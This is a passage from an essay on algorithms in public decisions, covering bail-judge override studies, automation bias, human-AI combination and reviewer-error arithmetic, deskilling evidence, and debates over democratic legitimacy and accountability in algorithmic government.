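Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with a model that the judges never saw. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who saw risk scores and could ignore them. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for a new arrest triggered a recommendation to detain.

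The judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release. Some of this was a difference of policy, because a judge can accept the tool's ranking of defendants and still want to release more of them than its designers did. To isolate skill at prediction, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

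effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

For a judge who released 85 per cent of defendants, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the 85 per cent with the lowest scores had been released instead. A positive result means that the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random. Both findings also appear in the version Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

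The best judges resembled their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They used the tool's inputs in much the same way as their colleagues but differed in how they handled facts that the tool did not use. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

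Some judges do spot exceptional facts that the algorithm misses. But a court could not easily let only those judges override it, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them.

Critics of automation can fairly object that these judges had little chance to exercise judgment. They generally decided from the report, before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. The study is therefore strong evidence about overrides based on a file, but much weaker evidence about what a judge could do after listening to someone.

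A recommendation can also change decisions for reasons other than the information it carries. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendation changed how much judges risked by making certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on a tool's advice can point to that advice if the defendant commits a crime.

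Public scrutiny, which raises the risk of blame, can make judges follow a tool's harsh advice more often without making their decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Shortly after the election, the judges returned to their usual behavior.

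Officials may keep following a tool after its advice changes. In June 2017 the risk tool that US immigration officers used in detention cases stopped recommending release and began recommending detention much more often. The officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and their supervisors partly offset this increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

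*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports a more encouraging result from a child protection hotline, where staff decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A fault had caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores, but staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong. Information from the call and from case records gave them a basis for doubting a score, whereas a judge with a one-page report may have no such basis.

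### Too much trust, too little, or the wrong kind

Researchers have found that people sometimes follow bad advice from algorithms (automation bias) and sometimes reject good advice from them (algorithm aversion). In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

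The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc got a different result in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Both groups followed it to a similar extent, so the researchers found no automation bias.

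A second experiment, with 904 people, confirmed this result but also found that participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it occurred with the expert's advice as well as the algorithm's. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a Dutch scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that officials had become more alert to the danger.

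Their finding on automation bias only compares two sources of advice. Participants trusted the algorithm no more than they trusted an expert, but they may have trusted both too much. Selective adherence is hard for an agency to notice. If managers check only how often staff follow the software, the rate may look ordinary even while staff give the benefit of the doubt to some groups and withhold it from others.

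Experiments from 2026 have not settled whether people more often trust AI advice too little or too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and finds that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI-assisted pathology, reports that doctors shifted their estimates towards the system's suggestions, and did so more under time pressure. More experienced pathologists relied less on the system, which protected them from its mistakes but may also have led them to ignore good advice.

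The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. An agency therefore cannot assume that a general rate of over-trust applies to its own staff.

### People and AI in combination

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments. It covered more than 100 experiments, mostly with the predictive systems that came before today's generative AI. In October 2026 the same researchers released *AutoAnalysis*, a second meta-analysis restricted to generative AI and based on an almost entirely different set of experiments. It drew on 420 papers and 1,955 measured effects.

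Both report Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A positive number means the person and AI together did better.

| Comparison | 2024 (mostly earlier AI) | 2026 (generative AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

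Which row of the table applies depends on what the agency would otherwise do. An agency that now relies on unaided caseworkers can expect better decisions if it gives them a good system, but one that could run the system by itself may lose accuracy by adding a caseworker. The 2024 analysis found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people had been better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI had been better. A plausible reason is that people who judge better than the AI can also tell when it is wrong.

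The 2026 figures need some caution. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular office. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, many of the experiments probably used models weaker than today's. Stronger models could close the gap in the second row, or widen it if people keep overruling systems that are right more often.

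Combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task, and people gained more from AI that explained its output. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### When a reviewer adds errors

A competent reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a system decides 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly reverses 5 per cent of the correct decisions. This removes 3 errors but adds 4.5, so the total rises from 10 to 11.5.

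She fixes 3 of the 10 errors, leaving 7. She also reverses 5 per cent of the 90 correct outputs, which adds 4.5 errors. The total rises from 10 to 11.5 because, although she is six times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a correct one, there are nine times as many correct outputs.

The same sum works for any system. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of correct outputs she wrongly reverses. The error rate after review is

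*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*.

Review breaks even when the errors she adds equal the errors she removes, so that (1 − *e*)*r* = *ec*. Rearranging gives

*r* = *ec* / (1 − *e*).

With *e* at 10 per cent and *c* at 30 per cent, the break-even rate is 0.03/0.9, or about 3.3 per cent. If she reverses more than about one in 30 correct outputs, the office would make fewer errors without her. If she reversed 5 per cent of correct outputs, she would have to catch 45 per cent of the system's errors to break even.

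The more accurate the system, the fewer correct outputs a reviewer can wrongly reverse before she adds more errors than she removes. If the system errs in 30 per cent of cases and she catches 30 per cent of those errors, she can wrongly reverse almost 13 per cent of the correct outputs before reaching that point. If it errs in 2 per cent of cases and she catches the same share, her limit is about 0.6 per cent. When an agency upgrades its software but keeps the same reviewers working in the same way, their reviews may therefore start to do more harm than good.

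The choice of cases she reviews also matters. In the earlier hypothetical benefits office, the software flagged 6,500 claimants, of whom 4,900 owed nothing. A caseworker who sees only these files and clears 30 per cent of the wrong flags saves 1,470 people from losing a payment. Total errors would rise only if she also dismissed more than about 92 per cent of the 1,600 correct flags. Review is far more valuable here because most of the software's flags are wrong.

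The calculation counts all errors equally. But wrongly depriving a family of its rent money does more harm than a small overpayment from the treasury, so a review that increases the number of errors can still reduce harm if the errors it adds are mostly the milder kind. An agency can estimate both of the reviewer's rates by mixing cases with known answers into her ordinary work. Without those rates, it has no evidence that its safeguard works. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar, makes a similar complaint about human oversight policies.

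### Does reliance on AI erode skill?

A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of errors today may catch fewer after a few years of relying on the software. The best-known evidence for this decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen in real time.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. It compared colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

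The decline matters to patients because doctors who find fewer adenomas leave more cancers to develop. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors or patients to AI. The later patients may have been at lower risk, for instance if doctors had begun saving the AI for difficult cases. Seasonal changes or other trends at the centres could also have contributed. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences between the groups, but they could not adjust for differences they had not recorded.

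*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. Among inexperienced doctors, the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. After adjustment for patient differences, the final rate showed no lasting change from the first. The rate among experienced doctors stayed between about 27 and 28 per cent throughout.

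This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and some inexperienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase. Among experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The two studies measured slightly different things, but their intervals overlap, so both are compatible with a moderate loss of skill.

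AI may also help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures once they worked independently. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

None of this research concerns caseworkers or judges. Caseworkers could find it harder than endoscopists to notice that their skills are slipping, because a caseworker who wrongly confirms a flag may never learn of the mistake, while an endoscopist who misses a growth may hear of it when the patient returns with cancer. This is a reason to measure reviewers' performance repeatedly, but it is not yet evidence of a decline.

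### A language model on the bench

Every comparison so far has had an outcome to check against, but legal rulings often have none, so it is harder to say what a comparison between judges and language models has measured. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment used four versions of the case, varying how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

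GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Federal judges showed the reverse pattern, while law students in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. If the right answer is whatever precedent requires, the model and the students outperformed the judges.

Posner and Saran resist that conclusion. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes them as suggesting that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from rules when following them would be unjust. Their blog post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), which they had the AI model Claude draft and then lightly edited, concludes that AI should support judges and not try to replicate them. A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says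 the result may show that judges are fallible, that they are wise, or that these are the same thing.

The experiment cannot distinguish between them, because it changed how likeable the defendant seemed. Likeability is not in itself a reason to think that a precedent has gone wrong. Aristotle's judge departs from a rule because the lawmaker, knowing the facts, would have made an exception. A judge moved by a flattering portrait is not doing this, even if the ruling is the same. A better test would keep the portrait the same and change a fact relevant to the precedent's purpose. If judges then made an exception and a model did not, the judges would have shown judgment in Aristotle's sense.

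Still, the result counts against the view that judgment consists of applying rules faithfully. If it did, experienced judges should have followed precedent at least as closely as students. Either experience had taught the judges something beyond following rules, or it had made them freer to indulge their sympathies. The experiment is too small to support much more than that, with only seven or eight judges for each version of a single invented case.

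A model that follows precedent in one experiment may not be consistent in general. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing the format of a question about the meaning of a legal text could lead a model to a wildly different conclusion, and that models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. If a court replaced an erratic judge with such a model, outcomes might then vary with the wording of the prompt. Newer models may be steadier, and a court could check by asking one the same question in several forms, which is much easier than testing a judge that way.

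### What accuracy leaves open

The bail studies can rank judges because the law in that city gave judges a single aim, which was to release most defendants while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. Judges could consider a fact about a defendant only if it bore on that risk. A sentencing judge may legitimately want to punish, deter and rehabilitate at once, and Angelova and colleagues accept that their method would be hard to apply to sentencing. A sentencing judge who departs from a prediction of reoffending may have predicted badly or may have been pursuing another lawful aim.

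Even a narrow aim has to be measured, and the measure can fail to capture it. The bail tool predicted arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do, so a model could improve its predictions by getting better at predicting police behaviour. A benefits office could train software to predict which claimants will repay money when asked. The software might be highly accurate while singling out people who are too frightened to appeal.

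Even if people agreed on the measure, they would still have to choose what to do with better predictions. With no change in its accuracy, courts could use Kleinberg and colleagues' model to reduce crime at the existing jailing rate, reduce jailing at the existing crime rate, or do some of each. Someone has to decide how many people awaiting trial should sit in jail to prevent one more crime, and being good at prediction doesn't give a judge or a software developer the authority to decide that for everyone else. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool's designers made part of that choice when they assigned a recommendation to detain to a score of 6.

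## Can people govern themselves if algorithms make public decisions?

Popular sovereignty is a people's self-rule, and it includes questions such as who may decide how many people to jail before trial. Personal sovereignty is a person's rule over their own life. Critics say automated decisions weaken both, mainly because so few people can understand how the systems work.

### A person's rule over her own life

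In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic statement of personal sovereignty, John Stuart Mill held that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds, and that society may coerce them only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg compared such a person to an independent state. An adult keeps authority over her own affairs even when she chooses foolishly, just as a state keeps authority within its borders even when it governs badly.

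Feinberg distinguished this authority from the capacity to govern oneself and from actually doing so. A woman who lets her brother make all her decisions may be capable of making them and has the authority to take them back at any time, but she is not governing herself.

Most automated decisions by public bodies do not violate personal sovereignty in Feinberg's sense. The part-time worker in the hypothetical benefits office has a claim to her payment, but public money is not part of her private domain. An agency comes closer to a violation when it tells people how to live. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they would have to change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents would have little choice but to comply, and they could not question whether the change had anything to do with the child's safety.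 Parents can raise that question with a social worker who sets similar conditions.

### Is there a right to understand the world?

Lee Bygrave, a law professor at the University of Oslo, has proposed a further idea, cognitive sovereignty. *Cognitive Sovereignty*, a notice from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc for a lecture he is due to give in November 2026, defines the concept as the ability and moral entitlement to understand our surroundings and our place within them. Bygrave leaves open whether it is a useful addition.

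If understanding mattered only because it helps people choose, valuing it would add little to valuing autonomy, which already includes wanting people to know enough to choose well. The part-time worker, for example, needs to know that two pay days in one month triggered the flag so that she can send in her pay slips.

The concept does add something in cases where knowing what happened would not change anything. Suppose the office has repaid the worker and scrapped the software, but she still wants to know what happened. Many people would think the office owes her an answer, even though she has no choice left to make. Bygrave's definition also extends beyond a person's own file to the society around her, including systems that have never scored her.

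That breadth is also a weakness. Nobody understands all of their surroundings, and most people live contentedly without knowing how exchange rates work. An entitlement requires someone with a duty to meet it, and nobody has wronged a person who cannot understand quantum mechanics. The definition combines an ability with an entitlement, which Feinberg kept separate, so it is unclear whether a person who ignores a good explanation has lost any sovereignty. The claim is more plausible if it covers only the systems through which some people exercise power over others. It then becomes a claim about government, and therefore about popular sovereignty.

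### Danaher's argument

Critics often call automated decisions illegitimate without drawing on political philosophy about legitimacy, according to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024). Danaher does draw on it, beginning with two simple accounts of what makes public power legitimate. On an instrumental account, only results matter, so a tax office is legitimate to the extent that it achieves its purpose. On a procedural account, people often cannot know the best result in advance, so legitimacy depends on how the decision is made, for example whether the people it affects can follow the process and contribute to it.

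Danaher prefers an account that combines results and procedure because relying on either alone has odd implications. Someone who cared only about results could approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, while someone concerned only with procedure could approve of a respectful hearing that predictably ended in disaster.

He then borrows an argument from the American philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. In Danaher's reconstruction it runs:

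1. Some outcomes are better than others regardless of the procedure that produced them, and people should judge a procedure's legitimacy by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising or reaching such outcomes.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, decisions are more likely to be legitimate if an elite with superior knowledge makes them.

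Estlund presents this as a threat. He argues that knowing better does not give a person the right to rule, because people who must obey a decision need a justification they can understand and could not reasonably reject. Even an expert who is right may be unable to offer such a justification.

Estlund had in mind a stable class of generally wiser citizens. Danaher, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, thinks the problem arises whenever a society favours certain decision-makers because they are more likely to be right, even if their advantage is narrow or temporary. A society might favour software for the same reason, which leads to his own argument:

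1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. Staff once shelved books with books, so anyone could find them. Under "chaotic storage", software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, and a worker needs the software to plot a route to it. Everyone understands that the purpose is efficiency, but no human could keep track of the barcodes and free shelves. Danaher fears governments will gradually get into the same position by adopting simple systems that work well and then adding more complicated ones.

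Danaher argues that citizens need more than a general understanding of the systems the state uses to coerce them. A defender of such systems might say it is enough for taxpayers to know that audit software looks for likely evaders, just as the warehouse workers know what the shelving is for. Danaher replies that respect for citizens as moral equals requires that they be able to examine and criticise the factors that count, though they need not follow every calculation.

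Danaher thinks governments could in principle buy software that people can understand, but he sees three obstacles. Trade secrecy and official secrecy protect many systems, machine-learning systems produce rules that their own programmers may be unable to explain, and each new program runs on top of others that different teams wrote. He also considers the suggestion that the programmers are the real rulers, and replies that if they do understand the system, the public has merely exchanged algocracy for epistocracy.

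His premise about participation and understanding is easier to accept than his premise about the trend. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) observes that digital systems can also make government easier to follow and help people deal with it. Many claimants would learn more from an online calculator that shows which earnings reduced a payment than they did from the old office. Whether government becomes harder to follow therefore depends on which systems it adopts, and his argument is strongest against machine-learning systems whose factors nobody can state.

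### Why not refuse, or compromise?

Danaher doubts that people could resist algocracy, even if it threatens legitimacy, because the devices that collect the data are everywhere and people depend on them. He also doubts that people should resist it. Understaffed tax agencies, for example, miss patterns that software can find, and the uncollected tax would have paid for public services. The bail studies give some support to his broader point that algorithms often predict better than officials.

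Resistance might also preserve unfair procedures. Danaher reports Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky also suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from a majority that benefits from that bias. Danaher does not endorse this, since programmers can build their own biases into code. But on a mixed account of legitimacy, a loss of public understanding must be weighed against any gain in fairness or results, so opacity alone cannot justify rejecting a system.

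Danaher next considers four ways to keep the software while restoring people's part in the decision. Human review is the most familiar, but reviewers cannot check reasons that no one can follow. If only experts can follow them, citizens and judges will have to trust the experts.

A more exotic idea is to improve citizens' reasoning with drugs or brain implants. Danaher replies that even the ablest human could not follow a process with billions of components. He allows that enhancement might work if the law also restricted agencies to software that the ablest people can understand, because enhancement could then raise everyone else to their level. But the enhancement technology may not arrive in time, wealthy people might get it first, and governments and companies would have reasons to oppose the restriction.

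Others recommend sousveillance, in which ordinary people record the authorities with cameras and other devices. A recording of the caseworker confirming the flag might embarrass her, but it would not show how the algorithm produced the score.

Finally, each citizen could have an AI assistant to interpret the government's systems. This is far easier now than when Danaher wrote in 2016, since anyone can give a decision letter to a chatbot. His objections still have some force. Large organisations have far more data than individuals do, and most people would depend on whoever built their assistant. They might also stop thinking for themselves. In the chess teams of the time that paired a person with a computer, top-ranked players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine too often. A chatbot may explain a benefits regulation well, but it cannot explain a score if the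 benefits office withholds the formula and the data.

### Is opacity itself the problem?

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) agrees that opacity can make government illegitimate, but argues that it does so only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. For example, if a statute entitles the part-time worker to reasons and the office can't give any because nobody understands the score, the office has violated her right. It would violate the same right if it understood the score but refused to explain it to her.

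Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have these obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards used to judge human rulers apply to them with less force. Critics would then need new grounds for calling algocracy illegitimate, which is a serious problem for anyone who objects to a state that an algorithm governs by itself. The argument matters less for the benefits office, which still has every duty it had before it bought the software, including the duty to keep its promise to give reasons.

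Human government is opaque too. Officials act on the kind of unstated profile that Schauer described, cabinets meet in private, and few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. Danaher accepts that people already rely on experts they cannot check. He regards this as a compromise that societies should overcome if they can, and worries that data-mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) argues that the threat Danaher describes has troubling implications for social justice but that governments also have good reasons to use algorithmic support, and tries to reconcile the two.

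A reasonable standard for legitimacy is that a citizen who makes an effort can find out which factors counted in a decision and why. No government has ever met the stricter standard that every citizen understand every decision. Neither an unexplained score nor a caseworker's unexplained hunch meets the reasonable standard, though a published scorecard may do better than either. But a claimant may understand the scorecard perfectly without having had any say in it. Few claimants had a say in the caseworkers' habits either, but they could vote for the people who ran the office.

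### What the powerful owe the public

The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a more detailed account of why understanding matters to self-government in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Software can concentrate this power. Courts in many parts of the United States have used a risk tool called COMPAS, and Lazar points out that the head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, anyone who wanted that much influence over bail had to go through legislatures and courts.

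Lazar thinks power needs justifying in three respects: what it is for, how people use it and who has the right to use it. Good results justify power only in the first respect. The other two require limits, fair procedures, ways to challenge decisions and, for those who govern, democratic authorisation. He adds a publicity requirement, under which the people who authorise power must be able to determine whether officials are using it properly and have the right to use it.

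To show why, Lazar imagines a town that uses software to choose 100 litter constables at random. The process is secret and nobody keeps a record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter you did not drop, but he cannot prove he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the stranger any authority, because authority over people depends partly on their being able to know about it.

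A sceptic could say that the constable has authority and only lacks proof. If a list with his name on it turned up a week later, the sceptic would say that his orders had been valid all along, while on Lazar's view they had not. But both can agree that a town should not appoint constables this way, and that residents had no good reason to obey a stranger. The practical case for explanation therefore holds whether publicity is part of authority or only evidence of it.

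Lazar holds that officials owe explanations to the person whose case it is, but primarily to the political community. If an official without authority reaches the correct result, the person concerned may have no complaint, but everyone else does, because they have a right to decide who exercises power over them. The explanation must satisfy a reasonably competent citizen. It can usually describe the system as a whole, though officials must be able to explain particular decisions when asked. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar would also require officials to show that the training data are appropriate evidence, that the process is robust and that the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons.

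Pamuk objects that Lazar's standards are too legalistic. In 2020 the UK government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades, based partly on each school's past results. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. Pamuk thinks the algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. The public still rejected it because they saw it as another advantage for private schools, and both the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

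Pamuk argues that an explanation of the choices behind the system helped the public. The government had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep to past averages, and people could connect those aims to the pattern of losses. In what she calls a system-level justification, officials explain why they chose the system's goal, how well its developers trained it for that goal, and who gains or loses. The public then decides by its own political standards whether that is acceptable.

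Publishing technical details does not achieve the same thing. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about the software it uses to screen reports of child maltreatment, and invited outside evaluations. Academics then disagreed about whether the tool was biased. Pamuk complains that county officials never publicly defended the trade-offs in the tool's design to the families it affected most, so the dispute stayed among experts.

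The exam case suggests that voters can control an algorithm without being able to trace its calculations. But conditions favoured them, because the algorithm did not use machine learning and a whole year group received their results at the same time and could compare them. Benefit claimants each get a separate letter, perhaps months apart, and may never discover that others lost money for the same reason.

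### Must the chain of authority end in a person?

Voters elect a parliament, parliament passes a statute, a minister runs a department under that statute, and a caseworker applies it to a claimant. At each stage there is somebody others can question or remove. If software replaces the caseworker, does the chain of authority break, or is it enough that people further up chose the software's goals?

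The American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr think existing US law can accommodate automated administration. Congress may delegate power to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle". Coglianese argues that machine learning demands even more precision, because someone has to state its goal in mathematical terms. The agency must also give reasons for its actions, and Coglianese compares this to relying on a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a food company for storing perishable food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. An agency could likewise explain in general terms what its software is designed to do and show that it performs at least as well as the old process.

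Courts have often deferred to agencies on technical questions, such as whether an instrument works. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, but what a statute means is a different question.

Coglianese also makes a democratic argument for algorithms. When a government works through thousands of officials, some may shirk, take bribes or pursue their own policies. Software has no interests of its own, so it may carry out the legislature's wishes more faithfully, provided that its designers answer to the public. He thinks people need more than this from government, and he wants agencies to keep giving them chances to talk to a human being and feel heard.

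The thermometer comparison works best when the law specifies what to measure. A food safety rule specifies a temperature, but the benefits statute does not specify a score, and the software calculates one by weighing facts in a way that no legislator or official chose. Pamuk accepts that such systems can easily meet existing due process requirements, but she thinks democratic accountability requires more. Coglianese and Lehr could therefore be right about the law, but that would not settle whether the public controls the system.

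Engin and colleagues say that some decisions require a person to be present in the act of deciding and to bear responsibility for it, even if people designed the framework. This "non-delegable core" includes decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. Unlike Weizenbaum, they leave open whether people judge better than software. They argue instead that authorisation is a relationship between human beings, so a chain of authority that ends in software does not lead to anyone.

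They accept that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge, but say that this improves what the system does without improving accountability for it. Adding a second AI system to check the first does not help either, since nobody can sanction or remove the second one the way voters can remove a minister. They also think the pressure to delegate grows as systems improve, because people become less able to second-guess them.

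Their reply to the claim that people wrote the framework is less convincing. They say nobody can specify these decisions adequately in advance. That is true of the widow whose bereavement the benefits rules did not mention, but not of every decision on their list. A fixed fine issued by a speed camera is coercive, yet legislators can fully specify the speed limit and the penalty in advance. A driver can find out who decided that 40 miles an hour deserves a fine, and having an official stamp each notice would add nothing to that answer. For decisions like this, it seems to be enough that people wrote the rule, as long as a person can correct a faulty reading.

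The case for a human decider is stronger where the rule leaves something open. Nobody in the benefits office decided that two pay days in a month should count as a sign of overpayment; the developers chose a goal and the software found the pattern. A caseworker could also make that mistake without anyone having authorised it, but the decision would be hers to defend or withdraw. If the software stops the payment by itself, nobody can answer for the result until someone in the agency adopts it.

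Even a conscientious person at the end of every chain would miss some losses of public control. Engin and colleagues give the example of software that ranks or removes online posts. Each decision may be minor and defensible, while millions of them together narrow what the public gets to read. To govern this, the public needs somebody who watches the overall pattern and has the power to change it. A chain can also lead to the wrong people. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament keeps control of data protection and medical device rules for the AI those services use. The voters who chose the body in charge of a hospital may therefore not have chosen the one that regulates its software.

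Another reason to keep officials in the chain, almost the reverse of Coglianese's, is that they can disagree and resist. *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) argues that a liberal state depends on such officials. The framers of the US Constitution assumed that human institutions would create friction, and software removes some of it. A government that wanted to cut off its opponents' benefits would need many caseworkers to cooperate, but if software made the decisions, it would need only one change to a program. Friction does not always serve the people, though, and local officials in the American South used it for years to obstruct desegregation. Whether software that reliably follows instructions strengthens popular sovereignty therefore depends partly on whether courts and voters can restrain the people who instruct it.

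### A prime minister and his chatbots

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he might ask them what others had done, or whether his government should think the exact opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. A spokesman for Kristersson said he did not give the chatbots sensitive information.

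Swedes had not voted for Kristersson's human advisers either, and he still made the decisions and had to defend them in parliament. By that standard, his case was much less worrying than the one in Gothenburg, where the city used a miscoded algorithm to place children in schools. *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025), an edited volume on AI and Swedish democracy, includes the Gothenburg case.

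Dignum's objection would become stronger if a leader began to accept a chatbot's answers because it was usually right. Danaher fears this kind of deference, and voters would find it hard to detect because the leader could present the answers as his own. Voters would have the same trouble with a leader who repeated whatever his chief of staff told him, but a chief of staff advises only one government, while leaders in many countries may consult the same chatbot. A company that retrains the chatbot can change the advice they all receive without telling any of them.

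## How can a state lose control of decisions it still formally makes?

A prime minister who asks a chatbot for advice can still ignore the answer, but he has less control over the decision if software also chose the documents he read and drafted the letter he is about to sign. A state can lose control this way inside its own administration, and also to the companies and foreign governments behind its software. In both cases, the prime minister still has the legal authority to decide.

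### Whoever prepares the file

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) distinguishes the right to decide, held by whoever can approve or refuse a proposal, from the capacity to govern, held by whoever gathers the evidence, drafts the options and sets the default. Niu calls the right *auctoritas* and the capacity *potestas*. The English terms are less likely to mislead, because Roman writers used the Latin ones almost the other way round. A magistrate held *potestas* through his office, while a respected man could have *auctoritas* without holding office.

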